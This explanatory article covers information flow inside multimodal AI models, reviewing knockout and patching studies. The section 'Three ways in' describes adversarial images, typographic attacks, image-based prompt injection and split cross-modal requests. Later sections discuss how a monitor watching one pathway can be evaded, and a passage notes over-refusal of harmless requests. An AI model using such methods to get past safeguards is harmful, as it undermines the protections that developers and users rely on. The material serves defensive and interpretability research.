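# How images, sound and text influence one another inside multimodal AI models, and what this means for attacks and defences

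## How images, sound and text are joined in one model

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text and images, and in many recent systems sound as well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all multimodal. Most multimodal models extend a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers one piece of a word at a time. The most common type of multimodal model is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

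Developers train multimodal models to decline harmful requests, mostly with written examples. A picture or voice recording therefore gives an attacker a channel that the training may cover poorly. How poorly depends on how the model processes a picture and where inside the model it combines the picture with the words. In the basic arrangement, the model converts the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each the same length as the vectors it uses for words. It then joins the two sequences end to end and runs the same computation over all the vectors.

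### One picture and one question

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with three parts: an image encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network, and a language model called Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 is old by now, but it is easy to follow, and *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three-part layout as standard.

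Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bus is. The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists LLaVA-1.5's encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, where "14" is the patch width. Since 336 / 14 = 24, the photograph becomes a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch becomes one token, which is one position in the model's input sequence. A token can also represent a piece of a word or a slice of sound.

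An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sound into vectors. This one has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and in each of them every patch can take in information from every other patch. The vector that comes out for a patch of red paint can therefore already reflect the wheels and windows around it. But these vectors live in the encoder's own space, which the language model has never met. The connecting network, or projector, maps them one by one into the space of the language model's word vectors. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in a line that, slightly simplified, is

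$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $f$ the language model, and emb the table that gives each piece of a word its vector. The semicolon means "followed by". The 576 projected vectors occupy places where word vectors would otherwise go, but they need not match any entry in the vocabulary, because the formula doesn't turn the picture into words.

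Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first used 558,000 image-text pairs to line up the encoder's output with the language model's word space, then tuned the model on 665,000 examples of instructions, many of them about pictures. The larger version took about a day to train on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Even at a much larger scale, joining an image encoder to a language model can take little training. Lee and colleagues left a 743-billion-parameter language model and a 400-million-parameter encoder unchanged and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about pictures, the combined system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them, since a good language model can answer many "visual" questions from the text alone. The training data contained only single images, and on tasks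 that require comparing several images, the pictures added only 1.8 points.

### Inside the language model

The usual input begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The image tokens follow, and then the question, as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) sets out. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 this sequence passes through 32 layers. At every layer each token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it at that point. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the rule by which a layer $\ell$ updates the hidden state of the token at position $i$:

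$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

At each layer, the new state is the old state plus the output of attention, $a$, and the output of a feed-forward network, $f$. Because each layer adds to the old state, information that enters early can persist to the end. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part of the language model that carries information between positions, so the picture can affect the answer only through attention.

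Attention runs in parallel units called heads. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of others to decide how much of each value to copy. Stacking queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head's output is $AV$, with

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

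The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a matching score for each pair of positions, and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that add up to one. The causal mask $M$ adds minus infinity to the scores for later positions, which makes their weights zero, so position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Language models have this mask because they learn to predict the next word, and a model that had access to later words would copy the answer.

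Because of the mask, image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after the picture. Suppose the system prompt fills positions 1 to 40, the picture 41 to 616 and the question 617 to 630. The image tokens' hidden states are then the same at all 32 layers, whether the user asks about the bus or the weather. Wang and colleagues consider this a handicap. When they fine-tuned models with a mask that let image tokens attend to the question, scores rose by an average of 6.2% across 12 benchmarks and three language models. Putting the question before the picture does not solve the problem, because the question tokens then cannot attend to the picture.

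The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the input. It multiplies that token's final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a word, appends it and repeats the process. When the picture comes before the question, the mask allows information from the picture to reach that first word by two routes. In the direct pathway, the last token can attend to the image tokens. In the text-mediated pathway, the question's tokens can first take up information from the image tokens, and the last token can then get it from them. The architecture doesn't determine which pathway a trained model uses.

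Not every model follows the strict left-to-right rule. PaliGemma, a small open model built for further training (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, *PaliGemma*, 2024), applies a causal mask only to the answer, so its image tokens can attend to the question. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) uses an intermediate version, in which image tokens attend to one another in both directions while text stays causal. Models also differ in the order of their inputs. Whether the image tokens can attend to the question therefore depends on both the mask and the input order, and both are worth checking before applying a result from one model to another.

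### Other designs

CLIP, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, comes from an older design with two separate encoders, one for images and one for captions. Training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The two sides work independently and meet only at the end, as *FuseLIP* (2025) points out in arguing for earlier mixing. No word of a caption ever attends to a patch. The result is a similarity score, useful for searching and sorting pictures, and not a written answer. (Even after this training, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space; researchers call the distance between them the modality gap.)

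Cross-attention designs keep the picture out of the text sequence. In the system that *Flamingo* (2022) describes, an encoder and a second small network compress the picture into a set of visual tokens. The developers insert new layers between the frozen layers of a language model, and in these layers the text positions attend to the visual tokens. Each new layer has a gate that starts out closed, so at the beginning of training the system gives the same answers as the original language model. Training then opens the gates as far as the pictures prove useful. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that a placeholder in the text marks where a picture belongs. Image information can enter only at the inserted layers, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 it is available to the text at every layer.

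Another group of models is trained on mixed data from the start. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studies two of them, Chameleon and Emu3. In these models, a tokenizer converts each image into codes from a finite list, much as text consists of entries from a finite vocabulary. A single network learns to predict both codes and words, so it can produce pictures as well as describe them. LLaVA-type models, by contrast, are trained to predict only text and use image tokens only as context.

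The newest variant drops the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of which have an ordinary image encoder of up to 550 million parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model instead cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sends their raw colour values through a single matrix of 35 million parameters straight into the language model. Such a model might therefore mix images, sound and text from its first layer on.

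In the early layers of Gemma-4 12B, the accompanying text and images hardly change how the model represents sound. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave the model a thousand speech recordings, each with a neutral text and a plain image, and then changed the text, the image or both. Up to layer 12 of 48, the hidden states of the sound tokens stayed well above 0.9 in similarity to the neutral run, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. After that, the similarity fell steadily. Image tokens showed the same pattern when the researchers changed the caption, even though the text came first and the image tokens could attend to it. In another test, the researchers processed text, image and sound separately in the early layers, then joined them and asked questions that required both the image and the sound. Accuracy was the same as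 with joint processing, so the early layers had in effect become encoders. In a second model, Inkling-Small, the sound tokens barely responded to their context until the last layer. A model can still use the sound in such cases, because text tokens can draw on sound tokens that do not themselves change.

So when a model has no separate encoder, the rest of the model has to do the encoding. It is unclear how common encoder-free models will become. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched series of models with and without encoders. The encoder-free models lagged on multimodal data throughout the measured range but improved faster with scale. When extrapolated, the fitted curves cross at about $10^{22}$ training operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. The researchers expect encoder-free models to catch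 up much later on captions and reading text in images than on science questions. As of May 2026, An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, still called fusion through an image encoder the dominant approach.

Researchers use the word "native" to mean different things, which causes some confusion. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses it for training a single model from scratch on interleaved images and text. Serra and colleagues also require that the model can generate images. An and colleagues count Qwen3-VL as native, although it has a separate encoder and produces only text. Google DeepMind applies the word to the whole Gemma 4 family, including models with frozen encoders. A finding about "native" models may therefore hold for only some of these groups.

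### How sound enters

Sound enters the model in the same way as images do. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. An audio encoder cuts the spectrogram into patches and gives each one a vector, and a projector (an "adapter" in that paper) maps the vectors into the language model's space. The model then processes one sequence of image, sound and text tokens. For video, this sequence often interleaves image and sound tokens.

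The smaller Gemma 4 models have a 305-million-parameter audio encoder that works in 40-millisecond steps. Each second of speech takes up 25 positions, so a ten-second spoken question takes up about 250. The encoder-free 12B model directly projects the 640 raw measurements in each 40-millisecond slice, without first computing a spectrogram.

Hidden states, attention, the mask and the effect of order all work as before. Harwath and colleagues note that Gemma-4 12B takes its input in the order text, images, sound, so its sound tokens can attend to its image tokens but not the reverse. A spoken request contains no written question, so the model has to recover the words that matter from the sound positions.

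### How models learn to refuse

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that language models need safety training because the text they first learn from contains plenty of unsafe material, which a model that has only learned to continue text can reproduce. The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model until it is likely to refuse such requests. The other main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) also describes direct preference optimisation, which learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The paper adds that, whatever the method, the refusals a model learns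 depend on its training examples.

Models trained too heavily in this way often turn down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and simple changes to the training have not fixed this. The effect can also be shallow. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites analyses of model internals which found that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of the answer, such as "I cannot". This ties refusal closely to the last token of the prompt, because the model produces the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this connection to measure refusal by adding up the probability that a model gives to typical opening words of a refusal before it has written anything.

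Vision-language models largely inherit their refusals from the language model inside them. Some safety training sets, such as VLGuard and SPA-VL, do include pictures, but *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) objects that they require extra training and protect only against what their examples cover. Refusals learned from text can still carry over to pictures, since image tokens pass through the same layers, but only if a picture produces hidden states similar enough to those of the corresponding words. In 2024 the two were often too different. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models on the same pornographic content as text and as images. Qwen-VL-Chat, an early open model, refused 70.64% of the texts but only 4.23% of the images.

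Later models do better, though very unevenly. Li and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 and found that they refused 79% to nearly 100% of plainly harmful written requests. When a harmful image came with a neutral written question asking for the steps of the activity shown, they refused 10% to 93% of the time.

### Three ways in

An attacker can alter the pixels of a picture or the waveform of a recording. An adversarial image is a picture altered to make the model misread it or misbehave. A program finds the changes by optimisation, and a person looking at the picture may notice little. Pictures and sounds suit this search better than text does, because a pixel's brightness can shift by a tiny amount, while a word can only be replaced by another word. The vectors the model produces from the altered input also need not resemble the vector of any word, so a filter that checks the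 written part of a request finds nothing wrong. When such an input gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse, researchers call it a jailbreak, as they do with purely written tricks.

Another way is to write words in the picture, which needs no optimisation. A vision-language model that can read a street sign can also read an instruction in an image, which reaches it through image tokens instead of word tokens. Researchers call this a typographic attack when the words mislead the model. If a model reads web pages or documents for a user, a third party can plant instructions in an image there, which is a form of prompt injection.

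An attacker can also split a request between channels so that neither part is objectionable. A photograph of a front door is harmless, and so is the question "How do I open this without a key?", but the answer could help someone break in if the photograph shows that the door belongs to somebody else. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* treats safe text and a safe image that are unsafe together as the case existing defences handle worst. Checking the picture and the text separately cannot catch it, because the harmful meaning arises only where the language model combines them, in its hidden states.

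## Blocking and swapping internal signals to trace an image to the answer

The architecture allows image information to reach the last token by a direct pathway from the image tokens or by a text-mediated one through the question. To find out which a trained model uses, researchers interfere with the model as it runs and see how the answer changes. Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others, to test whether the answer gets worse. Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another, to test whether the answer changes to match the other run. The two methods sometimes give opposite results for the same model and task, which causes much of the disagreement in this field.

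### Blocking connections

Attention knockout needs no retraining. The causal mask $M$ already keeps every position from attending to later ones, and the researcher closes some more of its entries:

$$M'_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } j \in S \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R$ is the set of tokens that would do the reading, and $S$ is the set they would read from. The row $i$ always stands for the token that looks and the column $j$ for the token looked at, as in the causal mask itself. (Papers are not always careful about this. Zhang and colleagues print the source token in the row, although their text describes the opposite. Taken literally, their formula would only close connections that the causal mask has closed already, and nothing would happen.)

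To test the direct pathway, a researcher puts only the last token in $R$ and all the image tokens in $S$. The text-mediated pathway has two links, and the researcher can cut either one by stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image tokens or by stopping the last token from attending to the question's tokens.

Suppose in some head the last token gives 0.5 of its attention to the question, 0.3 to the picture and 0.2 to the rest of the input. If the researcher blocks the picture, its weight becomes zero, but softmax still makes the weights add up to one. The question now gets 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and the rest 0.29. Knocking out one source therefore also increases the last token's attention to the others.

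Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because each layer adds to the existing hidden state and the information can cross at an earlier or later layer instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore block nine neighbouring layers at a time and slide this window through the model. Other groups block every layer at once. A common measure of the effect is the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of (0.32 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −60%.

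### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching starts with two inputs that share a question but differ in the picture. Say the question asks for a shape, picture $x$ shows a circle and picture $\tilde{x}$ shows a star. The researcher runs the model on the star and stores the hidden states. Then the model runs on the circle, but at layer $\ell$ the researcher overwrites the states of one group of tokens, $G$, with the stored ones:

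$$h'_{\ell}(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_{\ell}(\tilde{x}_k) & \text{if } k \in G \\ h_{\ell}(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now answers "star", the overwritten states carried the information that the answer depends on from that layer onwards.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure this with a restoration score. With $\tilde{y}$ for the answer that belongs to the other picture, here "star", it is

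$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P(\tilde{y} \text{ after patching}) - P(\tilde{y} \text{ before patching})}{P(\tilde{y} \text{ in the other run}) - P(\tilde{y} \text{ before patching})}$$

Suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.05 when shown the circle, 0.95 when shown the star, and 0.86 when shown the circle with patched states. The score is (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had as much effect as swapping the pictures. Salazar and colleagues use only pairs in which the model answers correctly for both pictures, and they clip the occasional score outside the range from 0 to 1.

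The score is most informative when tracked across layers. For the image tokens, it must start near 1, because overwriting them before the first layer is the same as swapping the images. If it then drops in the middle layers while the score for the question's tokens rises, the information has moved into the question's tokens. If it stays high until late in the model, and overwriting the question's tokens never has any effect, the last token gets the information directly from the image tokens.

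### Three answers from 2024

In 2024 three groups ran knockouts on LLaVA-1.5, among other models, and came to three different conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about everyday photographs, with 570 to 1,000 questions of each type. Three types asked the model to choose between two materials, two pieces of furniture or two positions. The others asked where something was in the picture, what two objects had in common (comparison), or whether certain people were running (logical). In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question's tokens from attending to the picture in roughly the first five layers cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Blocking them around layer 10 caused a smaller drop, about 21% for four of the six types and less for the comparison and logical questions.

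Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches that showed the objects named in the question from all the others. The other patches accounted for most of the first drop and the objects' own patches for most of the second. General information about the scene therefore seems to enter the question's tokens in the lower layers, followed by details of the relevant objects in the middle layers. The result then passes from the question's tokens to the last token. Blocking this link lowered the probability by up to about 30% for questions about an object's attributes. Blocking the last token's attention to the picture had almost no effect, except a slight one on questions about where in the picture an object was. They concluded that nearly all of the image's influence on the answer passes through the question's tokens.

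Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, using simple questions such as what is on the bed. To find where the information about an object is held, they first overwrote some of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens with an average token. Overwriting the object's own tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, spoiled 87% of the answers that the model had got right. Overwriting 40 random tokens spoiled none, and overwriting the 40 tokens that a standard attribution method ranked as most important spoiled only 50%.

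Neo and colleagues then ran knockouts on 100 questions, stopping the last token from attending to the object and its surroundings. Doing this in the first ten layers made no difference. In layers 15 to 24 it cut performance to 82% of the original, and across all layers to 67%. They took this as a sign that the last token reads the object directly in the middle to late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its performance with that link blocked in every layer, so it could often get the answer another way.

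(Later work mostly supports the first half of their result. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, removed the tokens covering an object, 8% of the image on average, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for naming the object fell from 58% to 19%. Removing as many random tokens left it at 57%. InternVL-3.5, a much newer model, fell from 83% to 33%. On the other hand, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that image tokens with a strong causal effect often lie outside the target object. Since the encoder mixes information between patches, a patch's position is only a rough guide to its content.)

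For longer answers, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that both pathways contribute. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and compared the objects in each description with those in the model's normal description. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and falls with every missing or invented object. Because the automatic comparison is noisy, an undisturbed model scores only about 0.8. When the tokens of the answer could not attend to the picture at all, the score was still 0.4. For a photograph of a pigeon standing on a bagel, the description still mentioned the pigeon but omitted the bagel. Information about the picture could reach the answer only through the prompt, a generic request for a description, so the prompt's tokens evidently held a summary of the whole scene.

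Blocking the prompt's tokens from attending to the picture did far more damage. F1 fell to zero, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to every patch. In one case the model output an apology for having no access to visual content. Allowing access to the picture only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model, restored F1 to between 0.75 and 0.81. Small details seem to come straight from the patches in those layers. When the model wrote about an object, its attention peaked on the object or within one token of it about 73% of the time.

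### Two pathways in one model

Salazar and colleagues reconciled these results by testing different tasks with the same method. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model from 2025. It had to name an object (recognition), say where one object lay relative to another (relations), or say where in the picture an object was (localisation). They drew 400 simple images of coloured shapes for each task and added photographs from existing collections. They then paired each image with one that had a different answer. For the drawings, they changed or moved the shape. For the photographs, they mirrored the image, swapping left and right, or, for recognition, used a picture of a different object that fitted the same question.

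In their central test, they overwrote the question's tokens at every layer with states from the partner picture and left the image tokens alone. The question's tokens then carried information about one picture and the image tokens about the other, so the answer showed which tokens the model relied on. On photographs, 96.7% of recognition answers followed the image tokens. For spatial relations, 91.4% of answers across 959 pairs followed the question's tokens. The recognition figure comes from only 61 pairs, mostly about what a person is holding, but the 8B and 32B versions of the model followed the image tokens every time.

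Patching one layer at a time gave the same result in more detail. For recognition, overwriting the image tokens affected the answer in most layers, while overwriting the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the image tokens mattered in the early layers, the question's tokens began to matter in the middle layers, and only the last token mattered in the final layers.

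The route depends on the type of image and the prompt as well as the task. Localisation used the direct pathway for drawn shapes (100% of answers) and the text-mediated one for photographs (89.9%). Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model may first have to find the object named in the question. Recognition was direct when the prompt required a single-word answer, but when the prompt listed the permitted answers, much of the information went through the question's tokens. Merely rephrasing the question changed little.

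This largely explains why the two 2024 studies found different pathways. Neo and colleagues asked for object names without offering options, which favours the direct pathway. Of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' study, three listed the possible answers, and others required the model to compare objects or locate them in a photograph. These features all favour the text-mediated pathway. InternVL3.5-4B behaved like Qwen3-VL, with somewhat lower scores. LLaVA-1.5 did too, except that it used the text-mediated pathway for localisation even with drawn shapes.

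### What a knockout cannot show

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts on the same tasks, and the results seem hard to reconcile with those from patching. The table shows the knockout results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the model received an image of random noise while the question's tokens kept their states from a run on the real image.

| Task and images | Answers that follow the question's tokens | Last token blocked from picture | Question blocked from picture | Accuracy with a noise image and the original question states |
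|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 100% |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Localisation, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localisation, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

For recognition on photographs, patching indicates that the last token relies almost entirely on the image tokens. Yet knocking out its attention to them at every layer raised accuracy by 1.4 points, about two images out of 146. Someone with only the knockout result would conclude that the direct pathway from the image tokens to the last token plays no part in recognition.

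The noise experiment explains the mismatch. The question's tokens hold enough information about the picture to answer correctly, even in tasks where the model normally ignores that information. When the real image is present, the model relies on the image tokens. If the researcher blocks them, the last token gets the answer from the question's tokens instead. Salazar and colleagues call this rerouting. They object to earlier work because a knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it normally does. To study normal behaviour, they recommend paired patching.

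(One entry in the table hides an oddity. For localisation with shapes, the restoration score in the noise experiment was only 0.08, although accuracy was 100%. Left to choose any word, the model wrote "center" in 399 of 400 cases. But among the four permitted answers it always ranked the correct one highest.)

The objection is valid within limits, but the evidence shows free rerouting in only one direction. Qwen3-VL easily replaces the direct pathway with the text-mediated one, but does worse the other way round. When the question's tokens were blocked from reading the picture, its accuracy on relations in photographs fell from 85% to about 50%, still well above the 26% it reached with no picture. The same block reduced LLaVA-1.5's recognition of simple shapes from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its score without a picture. Kaduri and colleagues saw a similar collapse. Some models apparently need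 the visual information in the question's tokens, even where patching suggests that the last token reads the picture directly.

Patching has its own weakness because it combines signals from two different pictures in one model. When those signals conflict, a model that normally draws on both image and text positions might appear to use only one. There is some evidence that models do draw on both. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports swaps at block 24 of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored by how much better a matching donor worked than a control. The score was 0.374 when only the image positions were swapped, 0.364 when only the text positions were swapped, and 0.879 when all positions were swapped, so each group held part of the needed information at that depth. The paper also warns against equating a token's position with the kind of information it carries, since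 a text position can carry a lot of visual information.

"Rerouting" suggests that a spare mechanism starts up when the usual one fails. Research on text-only models is divided on whether this happens. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that reveal their role only after the main ones are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups are active all along. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a model's main signal between +1 (intact) and −1 (reversed) and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the answer:

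$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ normally works against the signal. When researchers weaken the signal, this opposition shrinks, so the component seems to compensate for the loss. Of the 81 components they could test, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the change in the signal, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma_r$.

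Nobody has run this test on the two visual pathways, but the noise experiment supports the same conclusion. The states that Salazar and colleagues inserted came from an undisturbed run, so the information was already in the question's tokens without any blocking. A knockout also automatically shifts attention weight to those tokens. "Rerouting" is a convenient word for the result, but the knockout need not have activated another pathway.

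### One token, or a few heads

In the models discussed so far, information passes from many image tokens to the text. Serra and colleagues found a much narrower route in Chameleon and Emu3, which learn to produce both images and text from mixed data. In these two models, the single token that marks the end of the image accumulates a summary of it, and much of the visual information reaches the text through that token.

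When the text could not attend to this one marker token, Chameleon-7B's score for captions on a standard set of photographs fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Blocking all the other image positions but leaving the marker readable lowered the score less, to 0.27. Chameleon's question-answering score fell from 0.51 to 0.25 with the marker blocked and to 0.40 with the other positions blocked. Emu3 relies less exclusively on the marker. Its caption score fell most when the marker was blocked (0.63 to 0.33), but its question-answering score fell more when the other image positions were blocked. In LLaVA-OneVision, which is built on a pretrained language model, blocking the marker left the question-answering score at 0.80, while blocking the other image positions reduced it to 0.00.

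Patching confirmed that the marker carries content. Serra and colleagues took the marker's state from a run on an image of one animal and inserted it into a run on an image of another. Chameleon then preferred the inserted animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA's answers didn't change. The researchers attribute the gate to a combination of training from scratch, the need to generate images as well as text, and an image tokenizer that records local detail more than meaning. They also showed that the gate isn't permanent, since fine-tuning with the marker hidden from the text brought the model close to its normal performance without the marker.

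Salazar and colleagues excluded such markers from both their patches and their knockouts, which leaves a gap in their account. When they kept the last token from attending to the question, performance on relations in photographs fell by only 1.5 points, even though patching shows that this task depends on the question's tokens. They suspect that some information travelled through special tokens they had not blocked, though the last token may also have drawn information from the picture.

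A channel can also be narrow in the sense that few attention heads do the copying. Schaumlöffel and colleagues took 50 photographs, removed one object from each with an image editor, and patched the outputs of single heads from the original run into the run on the edited picture. They scored each head with a mediation fraction, which has the same form as the restoration score but uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the correct answer. A handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the effect, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. Setting these heads' outputs to zero damaged performance far more than doing the same to heads with scores near zero. The heads that matter for naming an object overlap little with those that matter for drawing a box around it. Still, removing the naming heads also spoiled the boxes, which suggests that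 the model identifies an object before locating its edges.

### Choosing between two descriptions of a video

With video, too, the point at which visual information enters the text depends on what the prompt contains. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 16 frames from a video, without sound, and two Italian sentences, one of which was wrong in a single detail. The 4,800 sentence pairs covered space, cause and time in 100 videos. On questions of cause, Qwen2.5-VL chose the correct sentence 81% of the time with the video and 62% with the sentences alone.

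The researchers then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video at every layer. Blocking the instruction to choose changed 4.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's decisions about causes, blocking the answer's own tokens changed 4.4%, and blocking the first candidate sentence changed 14.6%. Blocking everything in the user's prompt lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. Within the sentences, nouns were consistently among the words that depended most on the video. Testa and colleagues conclude that the models compare the sentences with the video while processing them, and that the decision draws on the sentences, which by then carry information from the video, instead of on the video directly.

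That fits what Salazar and colleagues saw when their prompts listed the possible answers. But Testa and colleagues used only knockouts, so the weak effect of blocking the answer's tokens cannot rule out a direct pathway. The model may normally read the video directly and fall back on the sentences when it can't. The evidence that the sentences matter is stronger, because blocking them did change decisions. There is little evidence on the order of events, because both models scored below chance there (43% and 44%). The wording may be partly responsible. When the caption contained "while", they chose correctly only 13% and 17% of the time with the video, and 12% and 25% without it.

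### Attacking or guarding a single point

All these experiments used harmless material such as shapes, furniture and pigeons, and none tested whether a harmful request follows the same routes. If it does, a defence that watches or blocks only one connection can miss harmful content that travels by another. Qwen3-VL could answer every task in the table almost as well with the direct connection from the image tokens to the last token closed, so removing suspicious content there would probably not keep a harmful picture from influencing the answer. Salazar and colleagues point out that methods that strengthen the last token's attention to the picture have the same limitation, because they act only on this direct pathway.

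The route also depends partly on how the request is worded, and in a jailbreak the attacker chooses the wording. A defender who has measured the route with one prompt format can't assume that it holds for another. Attackers who plant an image without knowing what the user will ask have a similar problem, because an attack that disturbs one set of internal states may fail if the user's question sends the information through others.

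Both pathways begin at the image tokens and end at the last token, so a check at either end would not depend on the route between them. But when the picture comes before the question, the image tokens in a left-to-right model contain nothing about the request, so a check there would miss a harmless photograph that becomes dangerous only when combined with the words. At the last token, the model has combined the picture and the words, but by then little computation remains before it produces its first word.

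Chameleon and Emu3 come closest to having a single point worth attacking or guarding, the end-of-image marker. Serra and colleagues warn that a small, targeted change to this marker could strongly alter what the model says about a picture. Their experiments overwrote the marker's state from inside the model, which an outsider who can only submit images cannot do. The fine-tuning that spreads image information over many tokens would reduce this exposure, but would also remove the one convenient place to monitor.

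## Reading what image and text states contain

Researchers use knockouts and patches to disturb the model and see how its answer changes. They can also examine its hidden states without disturbing it, which shows what information is available at each layer but not whether the model uses it. In Salazar and colleagues' noise experiment, for example, the question's tokens held the answer even in tasks where the model normally took it from the image tokens.

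### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on stored hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. To test whether the state $h$ of an image token records that a bus is red, they can fit

$$P(\text{red} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled pictures. If the probe works on new pictures, the state contains something correlated with redness that a weighted sum can extract, though not necessarily the colour itself. For example, if most buses in the training pictures were red, the probe may have learned to detect buses. If the probe fails, the state may still contain the colour in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to extract.

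The logit lens needs no training. A model normally multiplies only the last layer's state by its output matrix $O$ to score the words in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer $\ell$ at position $t$:

$$p(\cdot \mid h_t^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(O h_t^{\ell})$$

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaVA with pictures of a single colour. Four pictures of 576 patches each gave 2,304 states per layer. In the best layers, the top word was the right colour for slightly more than 20% of the patches. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but low for pictures that contain only one colour.

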